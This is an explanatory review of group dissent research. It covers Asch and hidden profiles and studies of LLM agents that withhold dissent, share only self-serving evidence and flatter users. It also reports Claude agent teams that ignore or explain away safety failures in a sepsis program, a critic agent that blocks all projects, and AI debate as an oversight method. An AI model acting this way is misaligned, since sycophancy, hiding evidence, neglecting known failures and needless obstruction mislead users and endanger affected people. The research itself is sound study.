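Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI copied a random team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, but this helped only when the decisions were largely separable. In the other, it recommended one computational decision for each team to change, given everything else the team was doing. This personalized advice helped on a much wider range of problems and, at low use, preserved or slightly increased diversity. It worked best when teams spent their own time on the decisions the AI could not advise on.

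The personalized AI has an unrealistic advantage because it has exact information about how each change would affect a team's score. The uniform AI only copies a successful team, so some of the benefit of personalization may come from better information. Making the personalized advice less accurate reduced the benefit only slightly. A real tool would also need information about a team's circumstances, many of which nobody writes down.

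### Two conjectures that AI refuted

In mathematics, AI has disproved a conjecture that experts expected to be true. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points in a plane has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled square grid with the same number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

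The Jacobian determinant of a transformation measures how much it stretches space around each point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a transformation built from polynomials has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it. For example, the transformation that moves each point (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and moving (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician needs only to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points end up in the same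 place.

These successes differ from the cases in which AI seems to narrow research. Mathematicians had already stated both conjectures, so nobody had to think of the possibility that they were false. The problems also required no large sets of measurements, which seem to influence where natural scientists use AI. Once mathematicians have checked a counterexample, it no longer matters how unlikely or unfamiliar it seemed.

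The most important difference between mathematics and biomedicine may be how easily AI-generated ideas can be checked. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that AI methods for mathematics can generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions at almost no cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Biomedical researchers therefore have to choose which hypotheses to test, so their preference for familiar ones matters more. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

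Both refutations gave surprising answers to well-known questions, so they are weaker evidence that AI can widen the range of questions scientists ask. But AI can help keep rival hypotheses under consideration in experimental science if its designers plan for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot from the 2000s that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Its hypotheses had to be written in formal logic, which is much harder to do for open-ended questions in medicine or social science.

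## Dissent in group discussion, among people and among AI agents

A rival hypothesis helps a group only if someone who holds it speaks up. A dissenter can give the others evidence they lack, make it easier for them to disagree, or lead them to re-examine the evidence. In experiments with people, dissent has had the last two effects even when the dissenter was wrong. Groups of AI agents also tend to settle on the majority's answer, and researchers have begun to measure how much open disagreement these groups need to correct a wrong one.

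### Asch's experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a majority that was plainly wrong. In his experiments (Asch 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*), groups of seven to nine male college students looked at a line and said aloud, one after another, which of three other lines was the same length. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds these accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of them before replying.

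People who matched the lines without a majority giving wrong answers made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 subjects who faced such a majority accepted its wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Some said afterward that they had copied the majority because they decided it must be right, while others said they had conformed under pressure because they did not want to spoil the results.

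Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but larger majorities, of up to 15 people, had little further effect. When one other person gave the right answer, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority.

Asch then had the dissenter choose a line that was even further from the right length than the majority's choice. Subjects' errors fell to 9 percent, so a dissenter who was wrong reduced errors about as much as one who was right. A dissenter whose answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's helped less. This reduced the majority's effect by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's choice.

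When an ally joined the majority after six rounds, subjects conformed about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment instead.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, though it is usually smaller. *The power of social influence* (2023) cites a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent. Most of the replications used male American students, but researchers have since found rates of 25 percent among male students in Japan and 35 percent among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* and *Manufacturing Pessimism* both criticize accounts of Asch's work for dwelling on conformity, although subjects gave independent answers about two-thirds of the time. This is fair, but a lone dissenter in a real group may also risk a job or a friendship, which Asch's subjects did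 not.

### Groupthink and hidden profiles

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for an excessive desire for agreement within a group, and blamed it for American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The idea became much better known than the evidence for it justifies. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that studies of groupthink mostly rely on people rating after the event how much dissent there was. Someone who believes that open argument leads to good decisions may recall more argument before a decision that turned out well. These studies also cannot easily show that dissent caused the better decision.

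To test whether disagreement affects a group's decision, researchers have to set up the disagreement in advance and then measure the decision. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a suitable task in 1985, now known as a hidden profile. The group's members together have enough facts to find the right answer, but each member's own facts point to a wrong one.

Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two job applicants, Ada and Ben. All three members know three of Ben's strengths and one of Ada's. Each member also knows one more of Ada's strengths that the other two don't. Each therefore sees Ben ahead by 3 to 2 and would vote for him. But together they know four of Ada's strengths, so she is the better choice.

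In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 percent did so when the facts were divided into a hidden profile. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for this. Members often start bargaining over their initial preferences before they have gone through the facts. They also tend to discuss facts that everybody knows, because more people can mention them. If each committee member independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own view, so Ben's supporters may leave out what they know about Ada.

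Stasser and Titus's groups solved the task 24 percent of the time when members received facts favoring the same wrong option, and 12 percent when the facts favored different wrong options. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. Disagreeing groups did better in a 2002 study by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues. Groups of three never found the right answer when all members began with the same preference, found it 5 percent of the time with one dissenter, and found it 50 percent of the time when each member preferred a different option. But there were only three options, so when each member preferred a different one, someone already favored the right answer.

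Schulz-Hardt and colleagues added a fourth option to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right. Their 135 groups of three chose among one strong job candidate and three equally attractive weaker ones. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement chose the best candidate significantly more often, even if no member favored that candidate at first, and more often still if a member did. Having one dissenter helped as much as having all three members disagree.

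The main reason was that groups with a disagreement discussed the case more intensively. A smaller reason was that they were less biased in which facts they brought up. A member with a wrong preference could help the others reach the right answer, like Asch's dissenter who chose the worst line. Asch's subjects could already see the truth and needed support to say it, while the members of these groups needed to hear facts from one another. Such disagreement helps only if someone in the group has the missing facts.

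### A critical rate of withheld dissent

AI agents also do badly on hidden profiles if they keep their disagreements to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, use a mathematical model to work out how much withholding a group can tolerate. Each agent has a private answer and a public answer, either of which may be right or wrong, and sees the public answers of several others. In each round:

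1. An agent that privately agrees with the majority states its answer.
2. An agent that privately disagrees withholds its dissent with probability c and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a.
3. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so if more of the others disagree. If it does reconsider, it has a fixed chance of ending up with the right answer.

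Suppose 100 agents in a very large group are right and almost everyone else is wrong. Let a be 0.5, and assume that an agent facing unanimous disagreement always reconsiders and ends up right 80 percent of the time.

If c is 0.3, then 30 of the 100 agents withhold their dissent, and 15 of these adopt the wrong answer. The other 70 speak up and persuade about 56 other agents to switch to the right answer, though 14 of the 70 switch to the wrong one. Speaking up produces a net gain of 42 right answers, or 0.6 for each agent that spoke, which Mansuri and colleagues call the net correction rate, γ. Since the gain of 42 is larger than the loss of 15, the minority that is right grows.

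If c is 0.7, 70 agents withhold their dissent and 35 of them adopt the wrong answer. The 30 who speak up produce a net gain of only 18, so the minority shrinks.

The break-even point is where the gain from speaking up equals the loss from withholding, or (1 − c)γ = ca. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. Discussion can then correct an overwhelming wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less than about 55 percent of the time. Above that rate, the group reaches the right answer only if enough agents have it at the start. If a is 0, c* is 1, so agents who go along in public but keep their private view can still recover as long as they sometimes speak up. The formula applies only if γ is positive, meaning that reconsidering leads agents to right answers more often than to wrong ones. Otherwise,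 speaking up cannot correct the majority.

### Tests on nine language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models. Each panel consisted of five copies of the same language model and had to choose between two job candidates. A shared briefing listed three findings in favor of the weaker candidate and one in favor of the stronger. Most agents also had one private finding in favor of the weaker candidate and two in favor of the stronger, so the findings they saw favored the weaker candidate 4 to 3. In many panels, one to three agents had enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate.

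The panels discussed the choice for three rounds. In each round, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. The researchers also asked each agent separately for an answer, saying nobody else would see it. They ran the panels with an instruction to be honest even when alone, with an instruction to value agreement, and with neither.

Agents withheld dissent most often when instructed to value agreement. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the further the withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion improved accuracy. Mansuri and colleagues found the same pattern on another set of hidden profiles and on medical diagnoses. The pattern was unclear on questions that required combining facts from several documents, where γ was always negative.

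Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often than the others, but their rates of withholding still exceeded their critical rates under every instruction. They tended to adopt the majority's answer privately as well as publicly, which raises a and lowers the critical rate, c*. With γ at 0.6, for example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers c* from 0.545 to 0.4.

Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for one model, increased the gain from discussion in all six models on which the researchers tried it. It did not consistently change how often agents withheld dissent. But agents that were right kept their answers at least as often (a was lower or unchanged), and agents that were wrong corrected theirs more often (γ was higher).

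The reasoning models also tended to reveal only findings that supported their own recommendation. An agent that favored the weaker candidate would reveal its one finding for that candidate and withhold the two against. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, even though it made worse use of the evidence it saw. This does not mean reasoning should generally be switched off, because the task fixed how many agents would be right at the start, whereas on most hard problems reasoning makes each agent more accurate to begin with.

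In a follow-up test on four models, the researchers replaced every agent's public answer with the majority answer, and the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they instead made every agent's private answer public, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The other three models were already stating their private answers, so encouraging them to be more candid would probably have helped little.

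"Withholding" is a somewhat misleading name for what the study measured. Mansuri and colleagues counted every round in which an agent stated the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence had persuaded the agent. The model also leaves out evidence sharing, and it predicted fewer recoveries from a wrong majority than occurred.

Disagreement among agents also tends to disappear when there is no right answer. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) had 25 agents with assigned personalities and opinions discuss contested topics for ten rounds, and compared each discussion with a run in which the same agents only reread their own earlier replies. Opinions ended up less varied after discussion in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 cases every agent with an opinion was on the same side. Even the isolated agents lost 44 percent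 of the original variance on average. Three sets of instructions meant to preserve differences mostly delayed the loss by about one round. The models were small, but the result is a good reason to record agents' separate judgments before they talk.

### Discussion compared with voting

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a method in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They reported that this was more accurate than a single copy on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Researchers usually call the method multi-agent debate, although the agents look for a common answer and do not argue assigned sides. The comparison with a single copy favored discussion, because several answers are usually better than one even if the agents never communicate. It would be fairer to compare discussion with a majority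 vote among copies that answer separately.

Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li argued in 2025 that discussion among copies of one model should not be expected to beat a vote. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the argument in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. An agent's belief is like a bag of five balls, three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, from which it draws its reply. The agent is right 60 percent of the time. It then hears a reply from another agent with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 it now has four right balls out of six, and with probability 0.4, three out of six. Its average chance of being right is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Mathematicians call a process that is not expected to rise or fall a martingale.

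Choi and colleagues assume that agents have no tendency to move toward the truth. In Mansuri's model, discussion can rescue a group only if agents do have that tendency. Which assumption is better probably depends on whether the agents have different information to share. Members of a hidden-profile group each have evidence that the others need. Copies of a model working on the same arithmetic problem all have the same information, although one may still notice another's mistake.

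Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared discussion with voting, using the same number of answers for each. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the vote was among nine separate answers. The researchers used 23 fairly small models because the strongest models get nearly everything right on such tests.

| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote |
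|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the two were about equal. It did not clearly beat the vote on any task, and it was significantly worse on common-sense questions. Agents also processed 3.4 times as much text, because they had to reread the discussion in each round.

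Discussion did not beat voting even when teams mixed different models. In 80 teams of three different models, discussion gave the right answer 88.4 percent of the time, and a vote among the same models 89.4 percent. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. But for the same effort, collecting more answers from each model and taking a vote worked at least as well as discussion. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent before any exchange to 87.2 percent after one, and then stayed level.

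Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that could affect other studies. At first, discussion between copies of one model seemed to be 1.8 percentage points worse than voting. Some discussions had grown longer than the models could take in, and the software had given no warning. After they corrected this, discussion and voting did about equally well.

Changes to the discussion may give it an advantage. Zhu and colleagues had a model generate ten answers and started the discussion with the five most varied. With one of their two models, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent. They also trained agents to report their confidence and to take account of one another's. In the example with the balls, if a right answer comes with more confidence and so adds two balls, while a wrong one adds one, the agent's average chance of being right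 rises from 60 to about 63 percent.

With both changes, discussion beat a majority vote on all eight sets of questions, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. But the comparison favored discussion, because the vote used five answers from a model without extra training, while the discussion generated about thirty from a model with it.

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changed which answers agents see. After each round, another model passed on only the answers that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, so agents no longer saw a minority answer alongside several copies of the majority's. The method also showed agents the previous vote and a measure of how certain each answer was. On four small models, its average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote.

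A final vote can still discard a right answer that a minority holds after discussion. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models remained split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. A majority vote was right on 74.3 percent of all the questions, while a perfect method of choosing between the two sides would have been right on 84.3 percent.

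But the majority was right on at least 235 of the split questions, so always siding with the minority would have been worse than voting. Asking another language model to read the discussion and pick a side also lowered accuracy, perhaps because that model shared the majority's errors. He and colleagues did better with a small statistical program that used signs such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments. When the program overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because they used the same questions to tune how readily the program overturned majorities and to measure its success.

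Voting is a sensible default for agents with the same information, and discussion is worth using only if it does better than a vote that takes the same amount of compute. Discussion has more to offer when the agents have different evidence. In a hidden profile, each agent's partial evidence tends to favor the wrong answer, so a vote without discussion is likely to be wrong too. Most of these comparisons used small models, so they are weaker evidence about the most capable ones.

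### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

AI agents often divide up a project instead of all answering the same question. A problem may then go uncorrected because each agent treats it as another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 to explain why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

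In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens among agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

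No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. Each agent or team therefore had to decide how much to prioritize patients' safety over cost.

Teams usually put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. But on a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and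 the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed its failures less often. When they did notice a failure, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the safety gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which could have been due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not control them, so even the larger figure does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

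They then tried several changes to the teams. The table shows the estimated improvement in safety over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points. For sepsis, safety means the share of cases caught, and for news, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
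| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements for the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. On the sepsis task, the lead seems to have helped by making sure that someone tested and repaired the program. The document did not lead to more testing, but it probably made agents more cautious in writing their own parts.

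Several plausible remedies did not reliably help. Agents still produced less safe programs when they reviewed one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager was also unreliable.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran a third set of tests in which agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most other models. A Claude model scored the proposals and all the agents were Claude models, so the remedies still need testing on other companies' systems.

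A safety lead's success seems to depend partly on giving the job to one agent, and not only on its permission to intervene. In another version of the team, every programmer was told to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix any safety problem in anyone's part of it, and this did not reliably help. The lead's job was to check the system, and unlike an agent assigned to disagree, it was free to conclude that nothing was wrong.

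## Devil's advocates and AI systems assigned to disagree

A group in which nobody disagrees can appoint someone to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church began having an official, the devil's advocate, argue against each proposed saint, and managers later borrowed the idea. Developers can now give the job to a language model, which will argue for almost any position and has no friendships or career to risk by disagreeing. Appointed critics seem to be better than no criticism, but in experiments with people they have usually helped less than dissenters who believed what they argued.

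### Appointed critics and real dissenters

In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk compared two techniques with unchallenged expert advice. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a rival plan based on different assumptions. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the unchallenged advice, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over it. Valacich and Schwenk later summed up the research more favorably in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both techniques improve on unchallenged expert advice.

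Unchallenged advice is an easy standard to beat, so beating it doesn't show whether an appointed critic can replace someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by giving both kinds of dissenter the same words, and recounts two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. Every participant favored compensation below $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Two of the other members seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

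Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the position they already held, which is the opposite of what the technique is meant to do. But the experiment measured thoughts, and thinking of more reasons for a position does not necessarily lead to a worse decision.

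One possible explanation is that people discount a critic who may not believe the criticism. Nemeth and colleagues examined this in the second experiment, published in 2001. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member worked for the experimenters and typed the same dissenting comments in every group. In some groups this person simply disagreed. In others the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew the advocate privately agreed with them, or knew the advocate believed the assigned position.

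The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. Even a critic whom everyone knew to be sincere prompted fewer and less creative solutions when the experimenter had assigned the role.

Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage, and that people engage less with a role-player because they cannot change that person's mind. The second explanation fits poorly when the advocate believes the assigned position, since that advocate can be talked out of it. Perhaps people stop treating an objection as a challenge once they know it is part of the procedure. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

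Real disagreement also did better than a devil's advocate in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), which tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others contained a dissenting minority, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement reduced this bias more, apparently in part by changing how confident the members were.

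An appointed critic may still help where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008), groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action, fell in groups that had both differing preferences and a devil's advocate.

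These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an appointed critic can be better than unchallenged advice and worse than a real dissenter. A group should hear any real dissenter it has before assigning the role to someone else, and if it has none, it can look outside. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It decided his argument was irrelevant.

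A unanimous group might also do better if it puts more work into arguing against its own decision. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff choose a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then have to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, though one firm's practice is only anecdotal evidence.

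### How sycophancy removes disagreement

An AI assistant could offer a second opinion whenever someone consults it, but its tendency to side with the user, called sycophancy, makes this less likely. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on those preferences can reward agreement as well as accuracy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

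Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the point in training at which models begin to drop an answer when the user objects. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Versions that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped their answers, while every version with later training did so to some extent. Preference training cannot be the only cause, because the behavior also appeared in versions that had learned from example conversations but had not yet gone through preference training.

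When the user objected and proposed another answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A user therefore learns little about whether the first answer was wrong when a model abandons it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, the user objects every time, and the model backs down half the time whether it was right or wrong. It then drops 50 answers, 40 of which were right, so a user who assumes that a dropped answer was wrong will be mistaken four times in five.

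But sycophantic advice does not always push people further the way they were leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing an investment portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision after chatting with an ordinary AI model, after chatting with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, or without a chat.

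The ordinary model gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected AI advice to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

If a model gives 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, about 38 percent of its arguments are still opposing ones. That may be more opposition than most people would think of on their own. Choices converged more when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. They converged less with the extra-sycophantic model, but did not end up further apart than with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it. Participants also found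 the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to build one.

The result is more reassuring about polarization than about shared error. Convergence helps a group only if its members move toward the truth. The ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, but participants became more confident on every kind of task. If the model had made the same mistake with everyone, it could have spread that mistake and left people surer of it.

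### AI critics in human groups

Developers can also instruct a model to object. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, put such a model into groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then the group saw a prediction from a separate AI program, RiskComp, and discussed the case before a final vote. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right in 66 percent of test cases overall but only 48 percent of those involving such defendants.

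The devil's advocate, built on GPT-3.5, opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. When it opposed RiskComp and took part throughout, groups became significantly better at judging when to rely on RiskComp, but mainly for the kinds of defendant RiskComp was trained on, not for kinds absent from its training data. An advocate that opposed the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp.

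The groups with the most effective advocate made the best decisions, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that chose its AI critic by user satisfaction might well reject the one that most improved decisions.

An AI critic might be especially useful to a junior employee who is afraid to contradict senior colleagues. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three participants playing seniors and one playing a junior. The seniors decided whether the junior got a bonus. The seniors' instructions favored a safe option, while the junior's favored a bold one. In half of the groups, a model posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private objections, which it reworded and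 posted as if they were its own. Every group also held one discussion without AI.

The model's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the discussion from 3.8 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. With the private channel, satisfaction fell to 2.9, and juniors felt less safe about disagreeing than they did without any AI. They had hoped the model would get seniors to consider their views, but seniors dismissed its messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The channel hid the junior's identity by presenting the objection as a routine one from the model, which, if Nemeth is right, made it much less effective.

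The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time, so even the version that juniors liked seems to have affected the groups' mood more than their decisions. The tasks had no correct answer, and each AI version was tested with only 12 groups, so the study cannot show whether either version improved or worsened decisions.

People may also respond to an AI critic by improving the details of a plan without reconsidering its direction. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their own, 15 worked through written prompts about conflicts among the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI agent on those people's behalf. The students with the agent then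 edited an average of 1.9 ideas, those with the prompts 1.6, and those who reflected alone 0.5. The difference between the agent and the prompts was not significant, so the benefit may come largely from good questions rather than from having an opponent.

Students in all three groups reported little change in the direction of their designs. Those with the agent could mark ideas as off limits to it, and 11 of the 15 did. Some protected the decision to use AI or a chatbot at all. When people can choose what a critic may question, they can keep it from challenging the assumptions they share.

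Two larger experiments used hidden profiles, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 groups of three, each choosing among three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, a model that had not been given the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when a consensus seemed to be forming too early. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of these groups, compared with 32.6 percent of groups without the model.

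That is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate was only one of three kinds of help, and the experiment did not test them separately. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore have come from holdouts joining a majority that was already right. The groups also had real disagreement from the start, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate.

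An earlier and larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay 2025), found no such gain. In it, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A model acting as facilitator got members to share more information, but neither it nor human facilitators significantly affected the decision. This experiment used GPT-4o, while the later one used GPT-5 and a different task, which may partly explain the different results.

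A critic with too much power could also stop a group from acting. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, ran four simulations in which language models managed a company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In one run, the critic set numerical conditions that every project had to meet before the company could go further. The company spent fifty years on small trials and never built a product. It also got the highest scores of the four, because the scoring rewarded caution and did not count missed opportunities. These runs are weak evidence about how AI organizations behave, because there were only four, they had no controls, and the same model played the company and its judge. The scoring problem also occurs in human organizations, where a critic who blocks every project never approves one that fails.

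### AI debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Unlike agents in a multi-agent discussion, the debaters do not look for a common answer:

1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, defending their own answer and attacking the other.
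3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to argue as convincingly as they can.

Nemeth's results are less of a worry for debate, where the judge has not committed to either side. Her participants were defending positions they had already taken.

The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The honest debater says 50,000 and the dishonest one says 51,000. The dishonest debater then has to state a sum for each half of the list. Those two sums must add up to 51,000, so at least one is false, and the honest debater points to it. The dishonest debater has to split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

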